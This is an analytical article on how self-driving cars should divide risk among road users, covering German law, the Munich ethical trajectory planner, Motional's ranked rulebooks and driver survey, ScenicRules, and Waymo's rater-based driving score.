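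Under the last part of Rule 9, people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not. The commission also reasoned that passengers have no duty to die for others. In its example, a car on a hillside road comes upon children playing. A human driver could choose to steer over the cliff, but a programmer deciding in advance would be choosing death for somebody else. Even so, the car may not save its passenger by sacrificing someone uninvolved. The commission did not define "uninvolved". The term plainly covers a child on the pavement, but it is less clear whether it covers a cyclist riding in traffic.

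The commission doubted that anyone could write satisfactory rules for genuine dilemmas. A court may find afterwards that a human driver acted unlawfully but, in the circumstances, without guilt, but programmers have to decide before they know the circumstances. Rule 5 therefore matters more for everyday driving. It calls for cars to drive defensively, avoid dilemmas, and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

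In August 2017, the federal government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

### What section 1e requires

In 2021 the German parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow Level 4 automation, meaning cars that drive without a human driver in areas the authorities have approved. Section 1e of the Act lists what such a car must be able to do. Parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), and the Library of Congress, in a 2021 summary, describe the section's provision on accidents in similar terms.

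German law requires a self-driving car to obey traffic law on its own and to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming at least one of several protected interests, it must weigh them and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The Library of Congress gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples.

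Parliament adopted the priority of life over property and the ban on weighing personal characteristics. It left out the rest of rule 9: the ban on offsetting victims against one another, the passage on reducing the number of injured, and the duty towards uninvolved people. If a car must hit either one person or three, the duty to reduce harm favours hitting the one. But if that person was out of danger until the car swerved, the Constitutional Court's reasoning counts against hitting them, and section 1e does not settle which consideration prevails.

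The ban on weighing personal characteristics also doesn't settle whether a car may favour its own passengers. Being in a car instead of on a bicycle is a situation, and not obviously a personal characteristic. A system might therefore comply with the ban whether it always protected the passenger first or the cyclist.

The accident provision also applies only once the car can no longer avoid harm. Other parts of section 1e apply earlier. A car that could continue only by breaking traffic law must stop in the safest place it can find and switch on its hazard lights. A human supervisor outside the car can direct it to make a manoeuvre, but the car must refuse if the manoeuvre would endanger people. None of these rules determines how much room to leave a cyclist. In the earlier example of a pedestrian at the kerb, cars with quite different values of w could all satisfy section 1e.

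Practice has done little to fill these gaps. The Federal Motor Transport Authority told the parliamentary research service on 27 April 2026 that no vehicle in Germany held an operating permit for Level 4, so the accident provision governed no car in regular service at that date. The authority has approved two Level 3 systems, which need a driver ready to take over, but these come under other sections of the Act. Their makers, Mercedes-Benz and BMW, announced early in 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and weak demand. Driverless public transport runs in many German cities, but only in trials.

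Legislators do not appear to have rewritten the duties on unavoidable accidents since 2021. In May 2026 the Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, described these duties much as the Library of Congress had in 2021. The government issued detailed approval rules in 2022 and rules on remote driving in 2025, and a 2026 bill simplifies the terms for Level 3.

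### Dividing risk instead of choosing victims

A car that overtakes a cyclist can move out towards oncoming traffic, which raises its passenger's risk, or pass closer, which raises the cyclist's. Probably neither will be harmed. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) argue in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that the ethics of driving should start from choices like this one. Engineers would then ask how much risk the car imposes on each person, instead of who should die.

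In 2020 an expert group convened by the European Commission supported this approach in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, which made 20 recommendations. As Geisslinger and colleagues describe it, the group treated crash dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk and wanted vulnerable road users to be protected about as well as everyone else. One of its members, Jean-François Bonnefon, had also worked on the Moral Machine.

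Thinking in risks makes the question more realistic, but somebody still has to answer it. Suppose the car has two ways past the cyclist, with these invented risks:

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total | Highest risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 5 | **6** | 5 | 4 |
| Q | 4 | 3 | 7 | **4** | **1** |

A planner that minimises total risk takes path P. One that protects whoever is worst off takes path Q, because the highest risk to any one person is 4 on Q and 5 on P. One that tries to equalise risks also takes Q. A planner that protects only its passenger would take P, so a manufacturer could choose P to please its customers and defend it as the safest choice overall.

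The Ethics Commission's vaccination argument does not settle the choice between P and Q, because some people are the cyclist more often than others. Someone who is the passenger as often as the cyclist faces an average risk of 3 if cars always take P and 3.5 if they always take Q. Someone who only ever cycles faces 5 under P and 3 under Q. The risks are equal for someone who is the cyclist in 60% of these encounters. The argument works when people cannot tell which side of a risk they will be on, but a bicycle courier can expect to be the cyclist in most of these encounters.

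### How the Munich planner works

Geisslinger and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, built a planner that combines several principles in one formula. At each time step, it generates many candidate trajectories and estimates the risk each poses to every road user. It sorts the candidates into four classes by whether they meet basic requirements, then takes the best non-empty class and drives the trajectory in it that scores lowest on the formula.

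Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

R = p × H

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go, with a bell-shaped spread around the most likely path. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

Δv = mass of B ÷ (mass of A + mass of B) × relative speed

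If a 1,500-kilogram car meets a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with her bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, her velocity changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. A second formula converts Δv and the point of impact into harm:

H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from American crash records, separately for people inside and outside vehicles, using the probability of a serious injury as the measure of harm. For each road user, the planner takes the highest value of p × H along the trajectory rather than adding the values together, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent.

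In keeping with the German rules, the harm formula leaves out property damage and personal characteristics such as age. But the same blow is more likely to kill an old person than a young one, so a planner that ignores age will underestimate the danger to old pedestrians.

The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and staying behind would not, the car stays behind. Trajectories above the limit remain available only when nothing better exists, and the planner then compares them by risk alone, without regard to time or comfort. In normal driving it adds up all three:

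total cost = risk cost + comfort cost + mobility cost

The risk cost contains the remaining four principles:

risk cost = w_B × average risk + w_E × average gap + w_M × (greatest harm)^γ − w_B × responsibility discount

The average risk can stand in for the total because dividing by the number of road users does not change which trajectory is best in a given scene. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle. The average gap, which represents equality, is the difference in risk between two road users, averaged over every pair. The third term represents priority for the worst-off, an idea from Rawls. It depends on the worst harm that any collision could do, regardless of how likely that collision is. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks this term to allow for the low probabilities of such collisions.

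The responsibility discount gives a person's risk less weight in the average if she helped to create the danger. The planner works out where each road user could legally and physically go, and assigns her some responsibility for a collision that could happen only if she left that area. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility because their vehicles' mass and speed endanger others, and a driver who runs into the car ahead carries more than the driver in front. The discount never reaches 100%, so every person's risk keeps some weight.

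### What the formula does with the two paths

In the cyclist example, the average risk is 3 for P and 3.5 for Q, and the gap is 4 for P and 1 for Q. With equal weights, the two terms add up to 7 for P and 4.5 for Q, so the car takes Q, which has the lower total. It would take P only if w_B, the weight on average risk, were more than six times w_E, the weight on the gap.

The term for the worst-off may make no difference here. If a collision would injure the cyclist equally badly on either path and only its likelihood differs, the greatest harm is the same. The planner then protects the person at highest risk only through the equality term.

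Suppose the cyclist has run a red light and the planner assigns her a responsibility of 0.5. The planner then counts only half her risk, so the average becomes 1.75 for P and 2.75 for Q. The car now takes P once w_B exceeds three times w_E, instead of six times. Visitors to the Moral Machine also favoured people who obey the law, so giving less weight to a rule-breaker's risk may be popular. But Geisslinger and colleagues leave the question of how much each violation should count to future research. They also acknowledge that software cannot easily distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

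Including equality can also lead a planner to choose a path that is worse for both people. A third path that puts a risk of 6 on both the passenger and the cyclist would be worse for each of them than P, yet its average of 6 and gap of 0 give it a cost of 6, against 7 for P. If the other terms were the same, a planner with equal weights would choose it over P. Philosophers raise a similar complaint, the levelling-down objection, against the view that equality is valuable for its own sake. The planner may seldom make this choice, because it usually has a better option, such as Q. Giving equality less weight would also prevent it, but would protect the cyclist less in other cases.

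### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recorded traffic, and the researchers designed others to be dangerous. They gave all the principles equal weight and compared the planner with a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk.

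Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone. The ethical planner put other road users, especially vulnerable ones, at substantially less risk than the selfish planner did, while the risk to the car's occupants stayed similar or rose a little. Vulnerable road users still bore more risk than the occupants because a collision hurts them more.

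These are the planner's own estimates of risk, so the test partly checks that the planner minimises what it was designed to minimise. Injuries in the simulated crashes are a more independent measure, and the advantage was weaker by that measure. Total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to imprecision in the risk model and the small number of crashes, and consider the crash results broadly consistent with the rest. The responsibility principle remains untested, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

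### Risk from the other person's position

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue that a planner should also estimate risk from every other road user's perspective. For example, an automated car might overtake a slower car through the slower car's blind spot and then pull in ahead. The automated car has tracked the other vehicle throughout and calculates little risk. The other driver hasn't seen it coming, so the manoeuvre is much more dangerous from her perspective.

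They find two sources of such differences. A collision can injure one party more than the other, and the parties may differ in how certain they are about what the other will do. They criticise the Munich planner for ignoring both. The criticism about injuries seems too harsh, since the Munich harm formula gives a cyclist a much larger Δv than the car that hits her. The criticism about uncertainty holds, because the planner uses only the car's own predictions.

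Their planner calculates two costs at each step. The egoistic cost is the risk to the car as the car estimates it. The altruistic cost is the risk to the others, as the car estimates it from their positions. The collective cost is the average:

collective cost = (egoistic cost + altruistic cost) ÷ 2

A user selects one of the three, and the planner searches for the steering and speed that keep this cost low while staying close to the intended route and speed. To represent the others' point of view, the planner models them as expecting the car to follow its planned path, but with some uncertainty. Models of what other drivers expect are still at an early stage, so the researchers set this uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high.

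They tested the planner in 683 scenarios: 547 at a T-junction, 71 where lanes merge, and 65 from recorded traffic on an American highway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic cost function and three times each with the collective and altruistic ones, at three levels of uncertainty. In one left turn at the T-junction, the egoistic car went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective and altruistic cars waited for it to pass. In one merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict it well, and slowed down to take a larger gap when they could not.

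Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one lowered the risk cost for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. It barely slowed the car, which covered about 52 metres on average at the T-junction, within roughly 1% of its distance under the egoistic setting. The altruistic setting did worst overall because it put the car at considerable risk without consistently making other road users much safer than the collective setting did.

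As in Munich, these percentages describe calculated risk, not injuries, and the simulated vehicles did not respond to the car. The three settings consist of traffic among vehicles, so they provide little evidence about pedestrians and cyclists. The results support the claim that a car can make others safer with a modest increase in its own risk, but they are weaker evidence that it has shared the risk fairly.

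In the cyclist example, if the passenger's risk is the egoistic cost and the cyclist's is the altruistic cost, the collective cost is 3 for P and 3.5 for Q. The collective planner therefore chooses P and leaves the cyclist with a risk of 5. Minimising the average risk also minimises the total, so it protects the worst-off only when doing so lowers the total. Tolksdorf and colleagues give a fuller account of each person's risk, including the danger of surprising someone, but they do not add a principle for dividing that risk.

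### Who chose the principles and the weights

Experts chose the principles in all of this work, and engineers turned them into formulas. Parliament gave two of the Ethics Commission's rules democratic authority but did not vote on equality of risk, responsibility or a maximum acceptable risk. A cyclist whom the car passes too closely could reasonably ask why a research group in Munich should decide how much her safety counts.

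Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and risk limit in their planner open and say that a social consensus among all road users should determine them. They also suggest that countries, cultures or even individual users might choose different values, and they plan to study what users prefer. These proposals can conflict. Many people would rather buy a car that protects them, so a setting chosen by the passenger could undo the protection that a consensus had given cyclists.

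An advantage of the Munich planner is that its code is open source, so critics can challenge its principles in a way they could not if those were hidden. Tolksdorf and colleagues report that Kirchmair and Paulo objected in 2023 that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose one another. They do conflict in the cyclist example, where minimising the total favours P and equality favours Q. This does not refute the planner, because it is meant to weigh conflicting principles, but it means that most of the decision depends on the weights even when the principles are agreed. Anyone can work out from the published formula that equal weights may favour a path that is worse for both people, whereas outsiders cannot check Waymo's rewards and penalties in this way because they are unpublished.

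However, publication helps only those who can follow the formula. Equal weights can still favour one term, because the terms can differ greatly in size. For example, a collision with a probability of one in a thousand and a harm of 0.5 has a risk of 0.0005. If the exponent γ is 1, the term for the worst-off is 0.5, a thousand times as large, and will dominate the result. If γ is 11, that term is also about 0.0005. Few citizens in a public consultation would notice this exponent, though it can affect the result more than the weights they came to discuss.

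Rule 12 of the Ethics Commission calls for guidance on programming automated vehicles to be as transparent as possible and reviewed by a competent independent body. Such a body could explain an exponent in a planner's risk formula as a choice that cyclists and passengers would recognise, such as how far out a car should move when it overtakes. Section 1e does not require manufacturers to publish the weights their planners use.

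## Motional's survey of drivers and its ranked driving rules

In 2021 Motional published a set of ranked driving rules and a survey that lets anyone compare the ranking with drivers' opinions. Helou and colleagues, who ran the survey at the company, called its data the Reasonable Crowd. Motional's specialists wrote the rules without seeing the answers, so the comparison shows how often experts and a group of drivers agree on what reasonable driving is. German law does not require manufacturers to provide either a ranking or a survey.

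### What the drivers judged

The researchers built 92 traffic scenarios in a simulator and sent a car through each in several ways, which produced 576 drives. Sixty-five annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, watched videos of two drives through the same scenario and picked the one showing "more reasonable driving behavior". They gave 40,560 judgments on 1,682 pairs of drives, an average of 24 per pair.

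These choices were much closer to daily driving than the Moral Machine's. About 14% of the pairs included a collision, and the rest were about things like how much room to leave a pedestrian or a parked car. On average, the car broke four of Motional's 14 rules per drive. It broke none in only 4% of drives, so annotators usually had to choose between two drives that both broke rules.

The simulated world was simple, with two small maps, constant sunshine, and no bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs. One of the 14 rules forbids hitting vulnerable road users, which would include cyclists, but the annotators never saw a cyclist. Other road users did not react to the car, and annotators could not always tell from the videos whether it had hit something.

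Helou and colleagues accepted only annotators with more than 3,000 approved tasks on the site and an approval rating of at least 97%. Annotators also had to pass a test of easy comparisons and report more than 20,000 miles of driving in North America. Experienced drivers can probably spot odd driving better than other people, but the mileage requirement excluded everyone who does not drive, including children, blind people, and adults who walk, cycle or take the bus because they cannot afford a car.

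This matters most for the rules that protect such people. For example, one rule requires the car to slow down enough to show a pedestrian in its path that it has detected her. Helou and colleagues explain that this rule concerns how safe other road users feel. Drivers are sometimes pedestrians too, but the survey included no one who experiences traffic only as a pedestrian.

### How a rulebook ranks two drives

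Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the parts supplier Aptiv, introduced the rulebook in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a function r that gives every possible outcome x a violation score r(x). Zero means full compliance, and higher scores mean worse violations. The score for speeding could be the time the car spends above the limit, perhaps multiplied by its greatest excess speed. The score for hitting a person could be the kinetic energy transferred to the body. No outcome is absolutely forbidden, because a car may have only bad options and still has to take the least bad one.

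A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with an order of priority. It ranks outcomes as follows:

x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In other words, x may break a rule more seriously than y only if x does better on a more important rule. If the rules form a single line from most to least important, this is the strict ranking described earlier, in which a lower rule only breaks ties.

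The rules need not all be ranked against each other. Motional's experts, for example, did not rank clearance from vehicles on the left above or below clearance from vehicles on the right. If two drives differ only in that one passes too close to a vehicle on the left and the other too close to a vehicle on the right, the rulebook does not rank either drive above the other. Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because they leave manufacturers free to decide details that the rulebook's writers do not care about.

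The order of the rules can change whom a car hits. In one of nuTonomy's tests, the planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second, too fast to brake in time. When all collisions counted alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more distance to slow down before the expected impact. The researchers then ranked collisions that would be the car's fault as more important to avoid than those caused by others, which protects the company from blame. With this ranking, the planner kept the car in its lane, where the expected collision with the wrong-way vehicle was faster.

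Censi and colleagues concluded that national or global regulations should set the priorities for safety and liability after an informed public debate, and that these priorities "should not be up to engineers". Manufacturers could then settle the rest. At the time, nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules, and the researchers estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

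### Strict priority against weights

In one pair from the survey, which Helou and colleagues label F, the car either passes much too close to a vehicle on its right or strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators who saw the pair preferred straying. Under Motional's rulebook, the close pass is the better choice, because driving on the correct side ranks above clearance on the right.

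A weighted sum could have agreed with the annotators. Suppose the drives have these scores, which are invented:

| Drive | Wrong side of road | Too close on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 0 | 3 |
| Slight straying | 0.2 | 0 |

With weights, the penalty for straying is 0.2 times the weight of the correct-side rule, and the penalty for the close pass is 3 times the weight of the clearance rule. Straying is preferred as long as the correct-side rule has less than 15 times the weight of the clearance rule. Under strict priority, straying loses with a violation of 0.2 and would still lose with one of 0.0002, however close the other drive came, unless the other drive hit something and so broke a more important rule. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule when they fall below a threshold learned from data. That would fix pair F, but the annotators would then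 help decide how far a car may stray towards oncoming traffic.

A strict ranking of rules has an advantage when the higher rule protects people. In another pair, the car hits either a vehicle or a pedestrian, and 29 of 34 annotators preferred hitting the vehicle. The rulebook also ranks hitting the vehicle as better, regardless of what else happens in the two drives. Helou and colleagues also trained several statistical models on the annotators' choices. A logistic regression, which learns a weighted sum, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, both ranked hitting the pedestrian as more reasonable. Neither model prevents other features of a drive from outweighing a collision with a person.

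Strict priority is also hard to compute in a moving car. The planner has to solve one optimisation problem for each priority level and then another for performance, and it may have to repeat this ten to a hundred times a second. Engineers often approximate the ranking with a single weighted sum whose weights are far apart, such as 100, 10 and 1. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, worked out when such a sum gives the same trajectory as the strict ranking. In their simulations, no single set of weights stayed valid throughout a driving episode, and the typical set was no longer valid at the next moment they checked.

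Much of the same team, at the lorry developer Torc Robotics, accepts this limit in a research planner described in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026). The planner uses large weights to put safety above traffic rules, comfort and efficiency, so a big enough gain on a lower-ranked goal can still outweigh a violation of a higher-ranked one. Even avoiding collisions is a heavily weighted goal rather than a hard constraint. A regulator who approved a ranking would therefore also need to check whether the car's planner follows it strictly.

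### How often the rulebook matched the drivers

The rulebook could not compare 118 of the 1,682 pairs, mostly because of the unranked rules on left and right clearance. For the remaining 1,564, it matched the annotators' combined verdict 78.9% of the time. Helou and colleagues then used a small decision tree, trained on the survey, to compare the pairs that the rulebook could not. This combination scored 78.4%, against 79.1% for the logistic regression and 82.3% for the random forest.

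The median annotator matched the combined verdict 84.1% of the time, which makes the rulebook's result look respectable, though about three-quarters of annotators did better than the rulebook and tree on the pairs they had judged. The annotators had an advantage because their own votes had helped to produce the verdict.

The results are more informative when divided by how far the annotators agreed with one another.

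| Annotators in the majority | Pairs | Rulebook and tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 57.4% | 60.9% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 86.8% | 93.3% |

On 326 pairs, or 19% of the total, at most about 70% of annotators agreed, so a rulebook that gives the minority's answer there has hardly made a mistake. The last row is more troubling because the rulebook and tree gave the minority's answer for roughly 100 of its 763 pairs, even though more than 90% of annotators agreed on each one. Variation among drivers cannot explain many of those mismatches, so either the rules need changing or nearly all the drivers were wrong.

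### What the combined verdict leaves out

To combine the annotators' choices, Helou and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons between pairs into scores. It gives each drive a score s and assumes that

P(x chosen over z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_x − s_z))

This model closely resembles the one behind the Moral Machine's voting system, with a slightly different curve, and software fits it to the recorded choices in the same way. If only two drives exist and annotators split 60 to 40, the drives' scores differ by about 0.4, compared with about 2.2 for a 90 to 10 split. Helou and colleagues kept only the sign of the difference, so in their accuracy figures a narrow preference counts as much as a nearly unanimous one.

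The model can rank two drives in the opposite order from the majority. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when annotators differ in ways the model's inputs don't capture, this kind of learning ranks options by Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the same result for an idealised case with unlimited data. In the earlier example of 100 voters at the kerb, 65 preferred continuing to slowing down. But slowing had 110 Borda points and continuing had 105, so if every voter compared every pair, the Bradley-Terry model would score slowing higher. This can happen because each drive's score depends on its comparisons with all the other drives.

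Giving each drive a single score also assumes that everyone shares one standard of reasonableness. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states the assumption that every option has one underlying value and that annotators differ from it only by a random bias. But a split of 70 to 30, like the Moral Machine's averages, may hide a minority that consistently disagrees, such as drivers who always want more room for pedestrians, and the model would treat their preference as noise.

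Motional's data might reveal such a group, because the company could connect judgments to individual annotators. A model like the one in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) estimates a consensus and, separately, the directions in which individual judges depart from it. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, cites a proof that comparisons of two options cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that researchers need rankings of at least three options. Reanalysis also could not recover the views of people whom the survey excluded.

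### The survey's second use

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, used the same survey to check a new rulebook, which they had written to test driving software. They collected 19 rules, which allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders of priority, far too many for anyone to consider. They therefore sorted the rules into groups and ranked the groups, an arrangement they call a hierarchical rulebook. For the comparison with drivers they used five groups, in this order:

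1. safety-critical rules, such as avoiding collisions
2. road compliance, such as staying on the correct side
3. safety-enhancing rules, such as keeping a distance from pedestrians
4. social interpretability, meaning that other people can predict what the car will do
5. precautions against possible future dangers

Progress and passenger comfort rank below all of these, but the survey data could not test them.

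This rulebook matched the combined verdict on 80.9% of pairs, and on 81.8% after Chang and colleagues tuned its thresholds. That is slightly better than Motional's rulebook with its decision tree, but the difference is about as large as the variation between test runs. The new study is also not fully independent of the earlier ones, because Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn co-wrote the 2019 paper on rulebooks, the Motional study and *ScenicRules*.

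Chang and colleagues then gave each scenario its own order of rule groups. They kept the safety-critical group at the top and swapped the others as long as a swap improved agreement with the annotators. This raised accuracy to about 86%. They take this as evidence that people's priorities depend on the situation, which is plausible. As they point out, an ambulance on duty may need to put progress above road compliance, and a car with weak brakes should leave more room.

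However, the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The four movable groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and a scenario has only about 18 pairs on average. Choosing the best of the 24 orders for so few pairs will usually improve the fit, even if people have the same priorities in every scenario. Chang and colleagues do not report testing the tuned orders on pairs left out of the tuning.

In one scenario, several pedestrians come close to the car. The default rulebook ranks clearance above predictability, so it favours evasive moves such as changing lanes, but most annotators preferred the car to hold its course. The tuned rulebook therefore ranks social interpretability above the safety-enhancing rules, including the margin around pedestrians, but keeps the rule against hitting pedestrians at the top.

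Chang and colleagues attribute the preference to responsibility, arguing that drivers did not expect the car to make room because the pedestrians had closed the gap. They suggest that rules could distinguish violations the car causes from those others cause. The Munich planner's discount for responsibility uses a similar idea. But nobody asked the annotators for their reasons. They may have thought a sudden lane change was dangerous, or they may have judged from the viewpoint of drivers, whom pedestrians often inconvenience. If the lane change was the problem, the car could have slowed down instead, and lowering the priority of the pedestrians' margin was the wrong remedy.

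The wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. In the default version, a car breaks the correct-side rule if any part of it crosses over. When Chang and colleagues counted only the position of the car's centre, the rulebook's result changed for 69 pairs. Under that version, the slight straying in pair F would probably not count as a violation, so the result would match all 14 annotators there, but agreement across the survey fell from about 81% to 79%.

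*ScenicRules* is meant as a test for other developers' software, so these choices could spread to their cars. Chang and colleagues ran two simulated drivers through 227 scenarios, and in every category at least three-quarters of the runs broke some rule. They grade each run by adding up penalties for the rules it breaks. A rule's penalty doubles for each rule ranked below it, so when all the rules are ranked in a single order, breaking one rule is penalized more than breaking all those below it. To score well, a developer would have to adopt the ranking, whether or not pedestrians had any say in it.

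### Whether a rulebook should agree with drivers

Helou and colleagues say they are not proposing their rulebook as the correct one. They use the survey mainly to find faults in it, and it works well for that. From the videos, they found that the rulebook had no rule about giving way to people on a crossing. In another pair of videos, 33 of 34 annotators preferred a slow drive close to pedestrians on the road to a much faster one that left more space, which suggested that the required distance should grow more steeply with speed. Both corrections would help pedestrians, so drivers do not always choose in their own favour.

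A third correction goes in the opposite direction. In that pair, the car either changes lanes to keep its distance from pedestrians beside the road or stays in its lane and passes closer. All 14 annotators preferred the closer pass, and Helou and colleagues conclude that the required clearance may be too strict. But the pedestrians, such as an old man or a mother with a small child, might want that clearance. The vote shows that drivers find the lane change excessive. It would justify a smaller margin only if drivers were entitled to decide how close a car may come to pedestrians.

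Developers who treat agreement with drivers as the goal have no way to notice this kind of problem. A rulebook that protected pedestrians more than drivers like would score worse than one that did not. The score also counts every pair equally, so a mistake about hitting someone lowers it no more than a mistake about lane position. This is how the random forest scored best in Motional's comparison even though it ranked a collision with a pedestrian as the more reasonable choice. The team at Torc found a similar problem with tests that reward a planner for resembling recorded human driving. On safety and traffic rules, its planner did almost exactly as well as the recorded drivers on average, but it scored 10 percentage points lower on the two rules that measured resemblance to them.

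Developers can instead limit what preferences may decide. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) propose a way to do this in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*. They write traffic rules as logical formulas and learn from people's comparisons only in ways that keep those rules in force. In a small trial with a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, their method captured preferences about as well as existing methods and did notably better when safety was also considered. Under such a scheme, drivers could choose how gently a car brakes for a crossing, but not whether it brakes.

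Somebody still has to decide how much room a car should give a pedestrian. Censi and colleagues wanted an informed public debate to settle such priorities, and 65 drivers choosing between videos without giving reasons are a poor substitute. A simple improvement would be to show the same videos to people who do not drive. If they also preferred the closer pass, the case for a smaller margin would be much stronger. If they did not, Motional's single result would have hidden a conflict between drivers and pedestrians.

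## Waymo's paid raters and the score computed from their judgments

Motional let its annotators decide for themselves what reasonable driving was. For an open dataset released in 2025, Waymo trained its raters, listed the faults they should look for and set how many points to deduct for each. University and company teams now train driving software to do well on the score computed from their ratings.

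### Choosing the scenes and the trajectories

For the dataset in *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) chose 4,021 segments of real driving, each 20 seconds long, because something unusual happens in them. They searched Waymo's driving logs with hand-written criteria and a language model, and people then reviewed the results. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, the automatic search kept 0.1% of the distance and the reviewers cut that to 0.03%. The scenes fall into 11 categories, including construction zones, pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, and animals or debris on the road.

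For each scene, a rater marks the earliest moment at which the event becomes visible and notes why. A prediction model generates up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds, and software selects a varied sample, usually fewer than 12, for raters to review. Raters choose three of these, at least one of which should be good driving, and score each from 0 to 10. They can score only the trajectories they are shown, so they cannot favour giving a cyclist as much room as she would like if none of those trajectories does so.

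Raters can also play the recording forward to see what other road users did next. This helps them spot collisions, but it also shows them things the car could not have known. In the earlier example of a pedestrian at the kerb, stopping looks needless if the recording shows that she stayed there. But she may have stayed only because the real car was slowing down. The recorded pedestrian does not react to the candidate trajectories, so she stays at the kerb even in one where the car does not slow down.

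### What the rubric trades

Every trajectory starts with 10 points. A rater takes off 2 for a fault of safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or for inefficiency, which includes hesitation and overreacting to distant road users. The deductions add up, and if a trajectory has several faults at once, the rater may take off more at her discretion. Assuming one deduction per criterion, and before any discretionary one, the rubric gives these scores:

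| Faults | Deduction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One breach of traffic law | 2 | 8 |
| Needless braking and hesitation | 1 + 1 | 8 |
| Near miss and late reaction | 2 + 2 | 6 |
| All five kinds of fault | 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 | 2 |

This score is a weighted sum, like the cost functions described earlier. Its weights are 2 and 1, so a car that breaks the law scores the same as one that brakes needlessly and hesitates. The discretionary deduction can even give the overcautious car a lower score, because it has two faults and the lawbreaking car has one.

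The rubric has only one deduction for safety, so it takes off 2 points whether the car hits a traffic cone or a child. No rater would give 8 to a car that hit a child. She would probably also deduct points for a late reaction and a breach of law, then use her discretion to lower the score further. The published deductions therefore determine the scores in mild cases, while scores in the worst cases depend on how severe each rater chooses to be. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory, and a near miss with a late reaction scores exactly 6 unless the rater deducts more.

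Waymo set these relative weights, and the raters applied them. Raters still had to judge what counts as a near miss or as "overly conservative" braking, but they did not decide whether a near miss should carry twice the penalty of needless braking or ten times the penalty.

### From three ratings to a score

Software under test will rarely produce exactly one of the three trajectories that raters scored, so Xu and colleagues compute a Rater Feedback Score from how close its planned trajectory comes to them. They draw a rectangle, called a trust region, around the point each rated trajectory reaches at three seconds, and another at five seconds. For a car travelling at 11 metres per second (about 40 kilometres per hour) or more, the region at three seconds extends 1 metre to each side and 4 metres ahead and behind. At five seconds, these distances are 1.8 and 7.2 metres. The regions shrink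 at lower speeds, to half these distances below walking pace.

The distance d between a plan and a rated trajectory is the larger of two ratios:

d = max(lengthwise error ÷ lengthwise tolerance, sideways error ÷ sideways tolerance)

If the rating is s, the plan earns

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

A plan inside the region has a d of 1 or less and earns the full rating. Outside the region, the score falls tenfold for each additional multiple of the tolerance. The final score is the average of the best results from the three rated trajectories at each of the two times, with a minimum of 4.

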